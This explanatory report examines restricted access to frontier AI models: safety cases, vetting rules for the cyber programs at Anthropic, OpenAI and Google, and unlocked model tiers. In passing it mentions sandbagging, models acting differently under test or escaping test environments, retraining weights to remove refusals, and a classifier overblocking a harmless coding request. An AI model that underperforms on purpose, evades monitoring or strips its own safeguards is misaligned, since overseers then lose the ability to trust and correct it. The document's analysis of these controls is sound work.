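# Restricted access to AI models when the evidence of safety is insufficient

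## What restricted access is and what gap in the evidence it covers

Restricted access means making an AI model available only to people or organizations that its developer or a government has approved. Everyone else gets a weaker or more tightly guarded version, or nothing. The practice grew prominent in 2026, as the strongest models became good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. That June, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, and Anthropic got permission to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). At the end of September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public (AFP, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety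 concerns*).

Developers restrict access for different reasons. OpenAI did so in June at the government's request, and objected to making the arrangement a long-term default. The most common reason is that the developer lacks the evidence to show that the model would be safe in the hands of anyone who signs up, but still expects some users to do a great deal of good with it.

### From internal use to open weights

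Developers have more options for releasing a model than "open" and "closed". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts generative systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Successive portions over a planned period | OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months of 2019 |
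| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A programming interface for queries, sometimes with tools for adapting the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but not every other component | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including training data | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

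Further down the table, outsiders can audit and study more, and the developer has less control. Solaiman treats gating, the choice of who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can add to hosted, cloud or downloadable release, so it has no row of its own. Restricted access is gating in this sense, and it is easier to enforce with some forms of release than with others. A developer can cut off a customer while the model runs on the developer's own servers, but not after giving the customer the file.

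At the closed end of the range, a developer can still use a model inside the company, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts as deployment. Anthropic concedes that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The article relays reporting by the news site Axios, which also tied unreleased models to the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

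At the open end of the range of access, anyone may download a model, but not everyone can run it. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, eleven days after it opened hosted access. Its guidance recommends at least 64 specialized chips working together, so most actors who can download the model are still far from being able to use it, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues more generally that whether people have the resources and skills to use a component matters more than whether it is available.

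### Lending the tool and keeping the blueprint

A model's weights are information that people can copy, and on the right computer they are also a working tool. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases a theory of safe deployment on separating the two. The developer lets people use the tool in limited ways, at arm's length, but withholds what they would need to rebuild or alter it.

He divides the necessary controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. A developer can build them into the software or apply them through procedure. For example, it could keep a language model out of medical diagnosis by turning away applicants who want it for that purpose, without changing the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by retraining the model or building their own copy. The use controls depend on them because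 someone who has the weights can retrain the model not to refuse.

Shevlane argues that developers cannot publish just enough "how to" information to allow only the good uses of a model. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose creators worried about offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code that turns its calculations into text. Users could not generate text without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of the model. Recipients can also pass information on, and the developer cannot take it back.

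On this reasoning Shevlane excludes GPT-2, which histories of staged release usually treat as the precursor. OpenAI first shared smaller versions that were weaker at harmful and harmless tasks alike, and it could not control what people did to them afterwards. Any model that runs on the user's own machine is similarly hard to restrict. Licence keys and encrypted weights exist, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether locking a model to particular hardware could work as a step towards open release.

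Shevlane also responds to the objection that restricted access concentrates power in the developer. He argues that open release lets each person use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it, so the way to spread power is to put access decisions under outside rules. This argument depends on the quality of those rules, and according to O'Brien, the federal vetting framework was not yet fully developed when American officials began approving OpenAI's customers in June 2026.

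### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

Engineers in other safety-critical fields justify a system with a document called a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted this practice to AI, defining a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if its developer deploys it to a particular setting. For catastrophic risks, the developer argues that the probability of disaster during a fixed period, the deployment window, stays below a threshold such as 0.1%. An evaluator, such as a regulator, then judges the argument. The setting is part of the claim, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise defines a safety case by reference to "a given context".

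The simplest kind of safety case is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried or a malicious user tried with it. Clymer and colleagues compare such a model to an infant trying to steal a diamond. All six steps of the argument have to hold.

1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways in which users or the model could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
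2. The team designs safe stand-ins, known as proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies. One example is a set of questions about bioweapon development.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after developers train it on demonstrations of how to do them.
4. That training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will stay incapable throughout the deployment window, whatever it learns and whatever software users build around it.
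6. The red team is good enough at inventing strategies to compete with real attackers.

A developer that establishes all six doesn't need to vet anyone, because step 1 already assumes an unrestricted model. This makes the argument attractive but also fragile. A tester can show that a model has an ability just by watching it succeed, but showing that it lacks one requires ruling out poor prompting, inadequate training and, for more advanced systems, deliberate underperformance. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, in which the model also fails much easier versions of the task. They think GPT-2 would meet this standard. They rate the method strong on the evidence it can give but weak on how far it extends to more powerful systems.

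Once a model can do something dangerous, the developer needs a safeguards argument showing that refusals, blocking software, monitoring and account bans will prevent the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction between safety cases based on a model's inability and those based on mitigations.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for a hypothetical assistant. Experts write a set of harmful requests. A red team tries to get them answered despite the safeguards, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. For practical reasons, the testers do not ban red-team accounts. Instead, they add the time the red team would have lost to a ban to the recorded hours.

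The developer then estimates how likely an attack is to succeed after a given amount of work and how much work attackers are willing to put in, which together give the expected harm. Safeguards increase the time needed to reach any given chance of success, so fewer attackers persist that long. The added risk is the expected harm with the guarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant, and it must stay below a threshold fixed in advance. The developer keeps testing after launch and commits to repairing weaknesses before the estimated added risk crosses the threshold, restricting access in an extreme case.

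This is demanding work, and the worked example covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Covering skilled or well-funded attackers would require a separate argument.

### Where both arguments fail

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on models' inability to cause a catastrophe, and that growing capabilities would eventually force developers to use other arguments. In practice the change has not been smooth, because a developer can lose the inability argument before it has another to replace it.

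A gap in the evidence of safety usually first appears when a developer says it is unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic said it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 needed its stricter ASL-3 protections, which guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it applied them as a precaution (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In July 2025 OpenAI said it would treat ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT agent system card*). In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the level at which a model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help (*Responding to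 the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

None of the companies claimed in these statements to have proved the danger, but they no longer had the evidence to rule it out. Anthropic's rules require it to strengthen protections in that situation, when it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic also reported that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches the threshold, and commercial release schedules leave little time for this.

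Uncertainty about a model's capabilities does not by itself lead to restricted access. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards, without limiting either to vetted users. Anthropic argued that its safeguards were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. These measures were narrow, mainly targeting extended, multi-step help with biological weapons.

Cybersecurity is harder to restrict because searching for a flaw looks much the same whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives defenders early use of its Mythos Preview model. By the time of the update *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, so Anthropic could not make an inability argument, which would claim that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. It had no safeguards argument either, since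 it wrote in the update that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

### Changing the claim

A developer in that position can withhold the model altogether, or it can defend a narrower claim. It can argue that giving access to particular users, monitored in a particular way, is safe enough, rather than that the model is safe in general. This is legitimate because a safety case is always about a particular setting, so restricting the setting changes what the developer has to show.

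Restricting access makes some things easier to show. Clymer and colleagues warn in the 2024 paper that the public may collectively spend far more effort on breaking a model's safeguards than its testers did. That imbalance shrinks when the users are a few hundred known organizations, and staff can investigate odd behaviour account by account. An attacker also has to pass the vetting, steal someone's credentials or recruit an insider before trying to break the safeguards.

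With restricted access, the developer relies on claims about people and institutions instead of claims about the model. Those claims depend partly on sound vetting. The criteria in Anthropic's 2025 scheme for exempting trusted customers from some of its biological safeguards were an established relationship, proof that the organization was legitimate, basic security measures and a record of compliance. These checks provide less evidence about each employee who holds a login than about the organization.

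Access can also leak, because even an honest customer can lose control of it. Solaiman observes that a developer cannot fully monitor whether users share screens or credentials. She also cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after its maker opened a hosted version as the first stage of a gradual release. If a dangerous model's weights leaked this way, vetting and monitoring would immediately stop mattering.

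The model itself also has to behave safely, and restricting access helps least with this. A model can break out of its test environment or pursue a goal nobody set even when its user is trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues' 2025 case includes the premise that a model acts in deployment as it did in evaluation, rather than behaving well only during testing. OpenAI took precautions against this problem with Astra before any customer had access. The company isolated test environments, limited network access, set up monitoring of the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard.

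Finally, the argument needs a condition for ending the restriction. Clymer and colleagues would have regulators reassess a system before its deployment window is extended. Without a similar requirement, a temporary restriction becomes permanent by default or ends when someone gets impatient. The following three conditions differ enough that a developer could meet any one without meeting the other two. Anthropic tied the general release of Mythos-level capabilities to better safeguards. OpenAI spoke of broader availability "in the coming weeks" for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is closer to a date than a test. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders privileged access, would give access to more defenders as they repair existing flaws and the security field matures.

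Clymer and colleagues repeat a concern raised by the inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, that people who write safety cases tend to leave out dangers they have not thought of, and evaluators may not notice. They propose a "risk case", in which independent experts argue against the developer. Restricted access seems to need a risk case at least as much as general release does, since the developer picks the users, writes the monitoring rules and often decides when the restriction ends.

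### A whole model or its unlocked version

The term "restricted access" covers two arrangements that require different evidence. In one, the developer keeps the whole model from the public, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon. This excludes people who wanted it for spreadsheets or essays as well as would-be hackers, but the developer does not have to show that any public version is safe.

In the other arrangement, the public gets a guarded model, and approved users get a version with some safeguards relaxed or one trained to refuse less. Anthropic's 2025 classifier exemptions were an early example, letting vetted customers use the same Claude Opus 4 as everyone else with some of the blocking software switched off. Anthropic kept the right to switch it back on. OpenAI later offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers of an access tier called Daybreak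 Red, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. *Asymmetry by Design* sketches similar tiers, with minimal safeguards for major software makers and security vendors, reduced safeguards for less mature but trusted defenders, and full safeguards for everyone else.

A developer that offers an unlocked version of a model alongside the public one needs two safety arguments. The argument for the public model rests on its safeguards, which anyone may attack. The argument for the unlocked model rests on limiting access to a few people, because its safeguards are weaker. A stolen account with access to the unlocked model is also more useful to an attacker, because the developer has already removed safeguards that the attacker would otherwise need a jailbreak to get round.

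## How applicants are vetted and admitted

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran a trusted-access program for cybersecurity, which gives verified users access to capabilities the company blocks for the public. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed admission rules, and Google publishes an outline.

### Anthropic's three tiers

For six months Anthropic ran two access programs side by side. Project Glasswing began in April 2026 by giving roughly 50 organizations early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic extended it to about 150 more. The original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6 Anthropic combined the two into one program with three tiers, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

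The table lists the main rules. An API key is a password that software uses to reach the model, and a penetration test is an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
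| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | The same, plus phishing-resistant login, company-domain accounts, organization-controlled devices, outbound network controls and background checks | The same as Red Team, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
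| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None |

Every applicant starts with an identity check. Individuals show a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*. An organization's owner or administrator applies for everyone in it and also provides its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work and attest that they have the required controls. Anthropic describes no inspection to confirm the attestation, so it seems to rely on employers' word that they have run background checks on staff.

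Red Team applicants also need documents. A testing firm can qualify with one strong credential in its own name, such as a recent credit in the CVE catalogue of known software flaws or an accreditation from a body like CREST. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. A company's in-house team must prove that the company runs a serious security program, for example with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its skill through certifications, public work or a redacted report.

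This evidence is good at showing that a firm exists and that its staff are competent. It is weaker evidence of their intent, because a patient criminal group could register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. Anthropic reduces this risk by preferring evidence it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A redacted report is harder to check than a registry entry.

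For Specialized Access, the applicant must show that it is authorized to test critical systems and must list the work it cannot do with Red Team Access. Operating a power grid is not enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government, but it moved existing Glasswing members into this tier without reapproval for the models they already used.

An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for rejecting an organization, some of which can apply to honest applicants. Anthropic may reject an organization whose main business is not defense or whose identity it cannot confirm. It also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or a government could compel access to them, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

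Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while the review continues. Anthropic also enforces the seat limits after admission. If an organization using the company's developer console exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose the program's access until the organization is back within the limit.

### Using the access for clients

Approval covers only an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, so a security firm needs separate permission for each service or product it sells. The rules on client work follow from the argument in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly and much lower when the user receives only a specific output, such as a patch.

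In a managed service, the firm's own staff operate the model and review the finished work before giving it to the customer. Anthropic accepts applications to offer these services and aims to process them in about a week. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, although in October it was not yet reviewing any products. It still does not accept products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic can remove a firm from the program for serving customers without approval.

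### OpenAI's program from February to November 2026

OpenAI began with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI proposed using identity and trust to help tell defenders from attackers, whose requests can look alike. It also proposed an invitation-only program for people who needed more permissive models.

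The pilot used automated identity checks. In April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it introduced the two current tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue covers defensive work with general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red gives access to specialized cyber models for authorized exploit development and security testing. Since November, Red customers have needed further approval for the most capable of these models, GPT-6 Cyber.

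Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says some have Red access as an exception. Individual applicants must be at least 18, live in a supported region and have a paid plan. OpenAI verifies them with a government ID check and the kind of "know your customer" checks banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Individuals also have to protect the account with at least one physical security key, a device that holds a login credential nobody can copy. OpenAI first said this rule would take effect on September 1, 2026, and later gave existing users until October 1. Anyone who turns off the required account protection can lose approval and has to verify their identity again. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision or tell applicants what the checks involved.

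Organizations take a longer route, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* breaks into stages.

1. An administrator submits a form describing the organization and the work it has in mind.
2. Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the organization's contact to confirm that the business is real.
3. OpenAI runs its own eligibility and suitability checks.
4. OpenAI approves the organization for Blue, Red or both. Approval for Blue does not carry over to Red.
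5. The organization's administrator switches on access for particular people or projects. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, and GPT-6 Cyber by default accepts programming requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, risk, intended use and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Because the last criterion concerns how much good the applicant could do, OpenAI might refuse a small firm that poses no danger. Buying other OpenAI products does not guarantee admission.

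Organizations also warrant by contract that their application answers are true, and they must report any material change. They may use the access only for authorized, defensive work by their own staff, and they are responsible for everything done with their approved credentials. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. If someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms and a third party brings a claim, the organization pays, and the usual caps on its liability do not apply. This wording could cover damage done by a thief or a rogue employee. The terms give organizations a strong financial reason to police their own staff, at least if they are solvent and within reach of a court.

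Government users accept further limits. They may use the access only for an approved government mission, government systems or protected infrastructure that a government has validated, and not for offensive operations. Contractors may take part only to support that work. OpenAI also bans all Daybreak users from building the access into customer-facing services, and directs firms that want to do so to a separate partner program.

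### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched Fairwind on September 2, 2026, for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the company had more than 650 participating partners.

Organizations apply through the team that manages their Google Cloud account. Google checks their security history and "record of ethical operations", according to *Fairwind Program*. Partners may use Google's cyber model for authorized attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis if the purpose is defensive or academic. They may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. They must use phishing-resistant login and track employees' use, and may not share or sell access.

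Google has not published the criteria for passing its background check, a list of required documents, a target review time or a procedure for reapplying. Its rules describe only organizations and include no route for independent researchers. Because applications go through account teams, an outsider cannot tell how much an existing commercial relationship affects the outcome.

### Whom the companies trust and who decides

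When an individual applies to Anthropic's Defense tier or Daybreak Blue, the company mainly verifies the applicant's identity. A passport ties the account to someone whom the company can ban and the police can find, but it does not reveal what that person intends. The check is therefore most useful against people who would not risk misusing a model under their own name.

When an organization applies, the companies trust it to choose which of its people get access. Anthropic limits its two upper tiers to members of the team named in the application. Access can be much broader in the Defense tier, because on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organization. All three companies also restrict what the access may be used for, but when they admit applicants, they know the intended use mostly from what the applicants declare.

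The developers make nearly all of these decisions themselves, which gives them a new kind of power over the security industry, as Axios described in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Admission already has marketing value. In August, Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026) reported a security company's acceptance into Anthropic's program as news. A firm that a developer wrongly rejects may therefore lose customers as well as a tool.

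Anthropic vets each member of its top tier together with the US government, as CNA reported in *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic has not explained what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant. Government involvement could add intelligence about front companies that no AI developer has. It also gives one country influence over which foreign banks and power companies can use the strongest tools. Anthropic is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the US and abroad. OpenAI describes no comparable government step for Daybreak, although it is tightening access for high-risk organizations and jurisdictions, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*.

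### How vetting errors add up

A reviewer can mistakenly admit a hostile applicant or refuse a genuine one. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply and 1% of them are hostile. Reviewers catch 90% of the hostile applicants and wrongly refuse 5% of the genuine ones.

There are 100 hostile applicants, of whom 10 get in. There are 9,900 genuine applicants, of whom reviewers refuse 495. In general, with *N* applicants, a hostile share *h*, a catch rate *c* and a wrongful refusal rate *r*:

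- hostile users admitted = *N* × *h* × (1 − *c*)
- genuine users refused = *N* × (1 − *h*) × *r*

One applicant in 100 is hostile, compared with about one admitted user in 940. But about 85% of the people reviewers refuse are genuine, because genuine applicants greatly outnumber hostile ones. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Hostile users admitted | Genuine users refused | Genuine users refused per hostile applicant stopped |
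|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 495 | 5.5 |
| 0.1% of applicants are hostile | 1 | 500 | 56 |
| 5% of applicants are hostile | 50 | 475 | 1.1 |
| Reviewers catch 50% of hostile applicants | 50 | 495 | 9.9 |
| Reviewers catch 99% of hostile applicants | 1 | 495 | 5.0 |
| Reviewers refuse 1% of genuine applicants | 10 | 99 | 1.1 |
| Reviewers refuse 20% of genuine applicants | 10 | 1,980 | 22 |

The share of applicants who are hostile has little effect on how many genuine users reviewers refuse, but a large effect on how many attackers they stop. When only one applicant in 1,000 is hostile, reviewers turn away about 56 genuine defenders for each attacker they stop.

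Demanding more evidence from applicants tends to exclude more attackers but also more legitimate defenders. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are attackers and the rest are defenders, and stricter rules raise the share of attackers caught from 90% to 99% but also raise the share of defenders wrongly refused from 5% to 20%. Reviewers then keep out nine more attackers and refuse 1,485 more defenders, or 165 for each extra attacker. The stricter rules are worthwhile only if admitting one attacker does more harm than refusing 165 defenders. That is plausible for tools that could take down a power grid and much less so for malware analysis, which supports having separate tiers of access.

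If a single attacker with access could cause a disaster, the chance that no attacker is admitted matters more than the average number admitted. If 100 hostile people apply and reviewers catch 90% of such applicants, judging each case independently, the chance of stopping all 100 is about 0.003%. Reviewers would need to catch 99.3% to have even a 50% chance of stopping them all. Vetting alone could not support a safety argument in this situation.

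Repeat applications let in more hostile applicants. If 100 hostile applicants each tried five times, with an independent 90% chance of rejection each time, about 41 would eventually get in. Real attempts are not independent. A reviewer who has seen the same passport before can check more carefully, but an attacker who learns why an application failed can fix the problem. OpenAI's refusal to explain failed identity checks makes sense for this reason, though it also means genuine applicants don't learn why they failed.

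The example also counts applicants rather than users. Suppose each of the 9,405 genuine applicants admitted in the original example were a red team of 75. If one member in 10,000 were hostile, the program would contain about 70 malicious insiders, seven times the number of hostile applicants who got past the reviewers. Anthropic's seat limits and background checks address these insiders, whom no check on the organization itself would identify.

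### What data the companies have published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear not to have published approval rates, counts of wrongful refusals or totals for revoked access. They have given rough figures for participation. Google has 650 partners, and according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI counts "thousands" of security professionals in Daybreak. Without the number of applicants, these figures do not show how selective the programs are.

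The published figures for review times are targets. In October Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days, and it later set separate targets for each tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported an expected wait of a few weeks for Red Team Access. The only published information about actual waits is Anthropic's note that these reviews are running late, which does not include an average.

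OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue. It removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologized and asked their owners to apply again under the current rules. This suggests the fault had let some people in without a valid check. OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected, how long the fault lasted or whether anyone had misused the access.

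The companies could estimate how many applicants they wrongly reject by counting those they later admit on better evidence. The share of hostile applicants they catch is harder to measure, because one who gets through looks like any other customer until something goes wrong. A developer could estimate it by having a red team submit fake applications with forged documents and front companies, just as red teams already test a model's safeguards. None of the three has reported running such a test.

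## How one model is given a public version and a restricted version

The unlocked versions that approved users get differ from the public model in which safeguards remain, and sometimes in extra training.

### What stands between a user and the model's full ability

The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and because this training changes the model's weights, the refusals apply wherever the model runs. OpenAI published an example from GPT-5.5, its general model in the spring of 2026. A user asked for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The model declined and offered to write a tool that checks whether a system runs the vulnerable version.

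OpenAI showed another possible response to the same request, in which its system flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk and pointed the user to the trusted-access program. Classifiers work in this system around the model. They are separate programs that score requests and answers, so a developer can switch them off for one customer without retraining the model.

Classifiers also block harmless work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to find interesting patterns in some new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a code change. The safeguards blocked the request as an apparent breach of Anthropic's usage policy.

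Rerouting makes such mistakes less harmful, because the developer passes a risky request to a weaker model and the user still gets an answer. How safe this is depends on the weaker model. Anthropic reroutes certain requests from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The safeguards argument for Fable 5 therefore relies partly on an inability argument for Opus 4.8. That inability argument is incomplete, because Anthropic also put Opus 4.8 in its Cyber Verification Program, which would make little sense if the model needed no cyber safeguards of its own.

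To make the restricted version, a developer can continue training a copy of the model so that it refuses approved users less often. The developer may also train it to be better at the restricted work. This training changes the weights, so the developer has to test the model again.

A developer can also build the restricted model into a product that limits which outputs users receive. Anthropic lets customers on its Enterprise plans run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and suggests patches. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, customers receive only certain outputs, such as the flaw or the patch, and a person has to approve each fix. The model would refuse a request to steal data.

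### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and suspended it later that month. It offered approved defenders Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 rerouted certain requests related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on a stronger model's output to copy its abilities).

On September 1, Anthropic replaced the pair with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as "two configurations" of one model. Their outer layers differ, but both keep the trained refusals. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests for programming and computer use about as often as Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

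Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards restricted. It still redirects penetration tests, exploit writing and scans of compiled programs to Opus models. Anthropic's announcement did not explain why it treats compiled programs differently from source code. One plausible reason is that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. The distinction is rough, since attackers can also read open-source code.

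Anthropic expects about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session than with Fable 5's original cyber safeguards. Part of that drop comes from allowing vulnerability searches that the company used to block, not from classifiers getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

The safeguards also affect work unrelated to attacks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When the safeguards intervened, Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 the biology tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. The effect varies by field. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers the next pair of models, reports a smaller gap on a test of scientific research, with Fable 5.2 at 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 at 75.3%.

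Anthropic also varies the strictness of the classifiers by model. It made them less strict on Opus 5 than on Fable 5 and expected roughly 85% fewer interventions, SecurityWeek reported. The company said it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks.

### Fifty trials at each tier

In October 2026 Anthropic tested how much each of its three access tiers unlocks in Claude Opus 5.5, a model it also sells to the public. It used CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of ten challenges that measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation under realistic constraints. With the safeguards configured for each tier, the model attempted every challenge five times, for a total of 50 trials per tier. Help Net Security reported the results for the tiers, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the figure for the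 model without safeguards.

| Safeguards on Opus 5.5 | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the trial | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| None | Not applicable | 67.6% |

Under Defense Access, the model succeeded in every trial that the safeguards did not interrupt. The tier stops the model when a classifier is triggered but does not reduce its skill, and some of the 46 blocked trials may have produced useful partial work before the block. Anthropic still wants a high number of blocks on this benchmark, because Defense Access covers malware analysis and checking flaws, while the benchmark requires a whole attack.

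Under Red Team Access the model completed 68% of its trials, compared with 67.6% without safeguards, so the remaining safeguards did not measurably reduce its success on this benchmark. The 67.6% must come from a separate set of runs, since no whole number of successes in 50 trials gives that percentage. ETV Bharat equates the unguarded model with Specialized Access, but that tier still has some blocks. Red Team Access also keeps real-time blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. None fired in 50 trials, so the ten challenges probably involved few such actions. The benchmark therefore can't show how the two upper tiers differ.

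The 50 blocked trials show that the public safeguards recognize an attack when someone asks for it openly. Neither account of the trials mentions anyone disguising a request or trying to get around the blocks. The results made Anthropic confident that it can share advanced cyber skills safely with more defenders, but they support a narrower conclusion than that.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue and the Cyber models

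GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model from the summer of 2026, is already capable of carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that it completed a 32-step simulated operation called "The Last Ones" in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The public version has system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests, in addition to the model's own refusals.

The Daybreak Blue tier removes the system-level safeguards but leaves the trained refusals in place. For the Daybreak Red tier, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, starting from Sol. OpenAI intended the extra training to reduce refusals and improve the model at tasks such as finding unknown flaws and combining several exploits into one attack.

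OpenAI compared the versions on an internal test it calls the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test measures how often a model responds to requests for things like bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer.

| Version | What remains in place | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | System-level safeguards and trained refusals | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Trained refusals | 2.0% |
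| GPT-5.5 Cyber, Daybreak Red | Fewer trained refusals | 57.3% |
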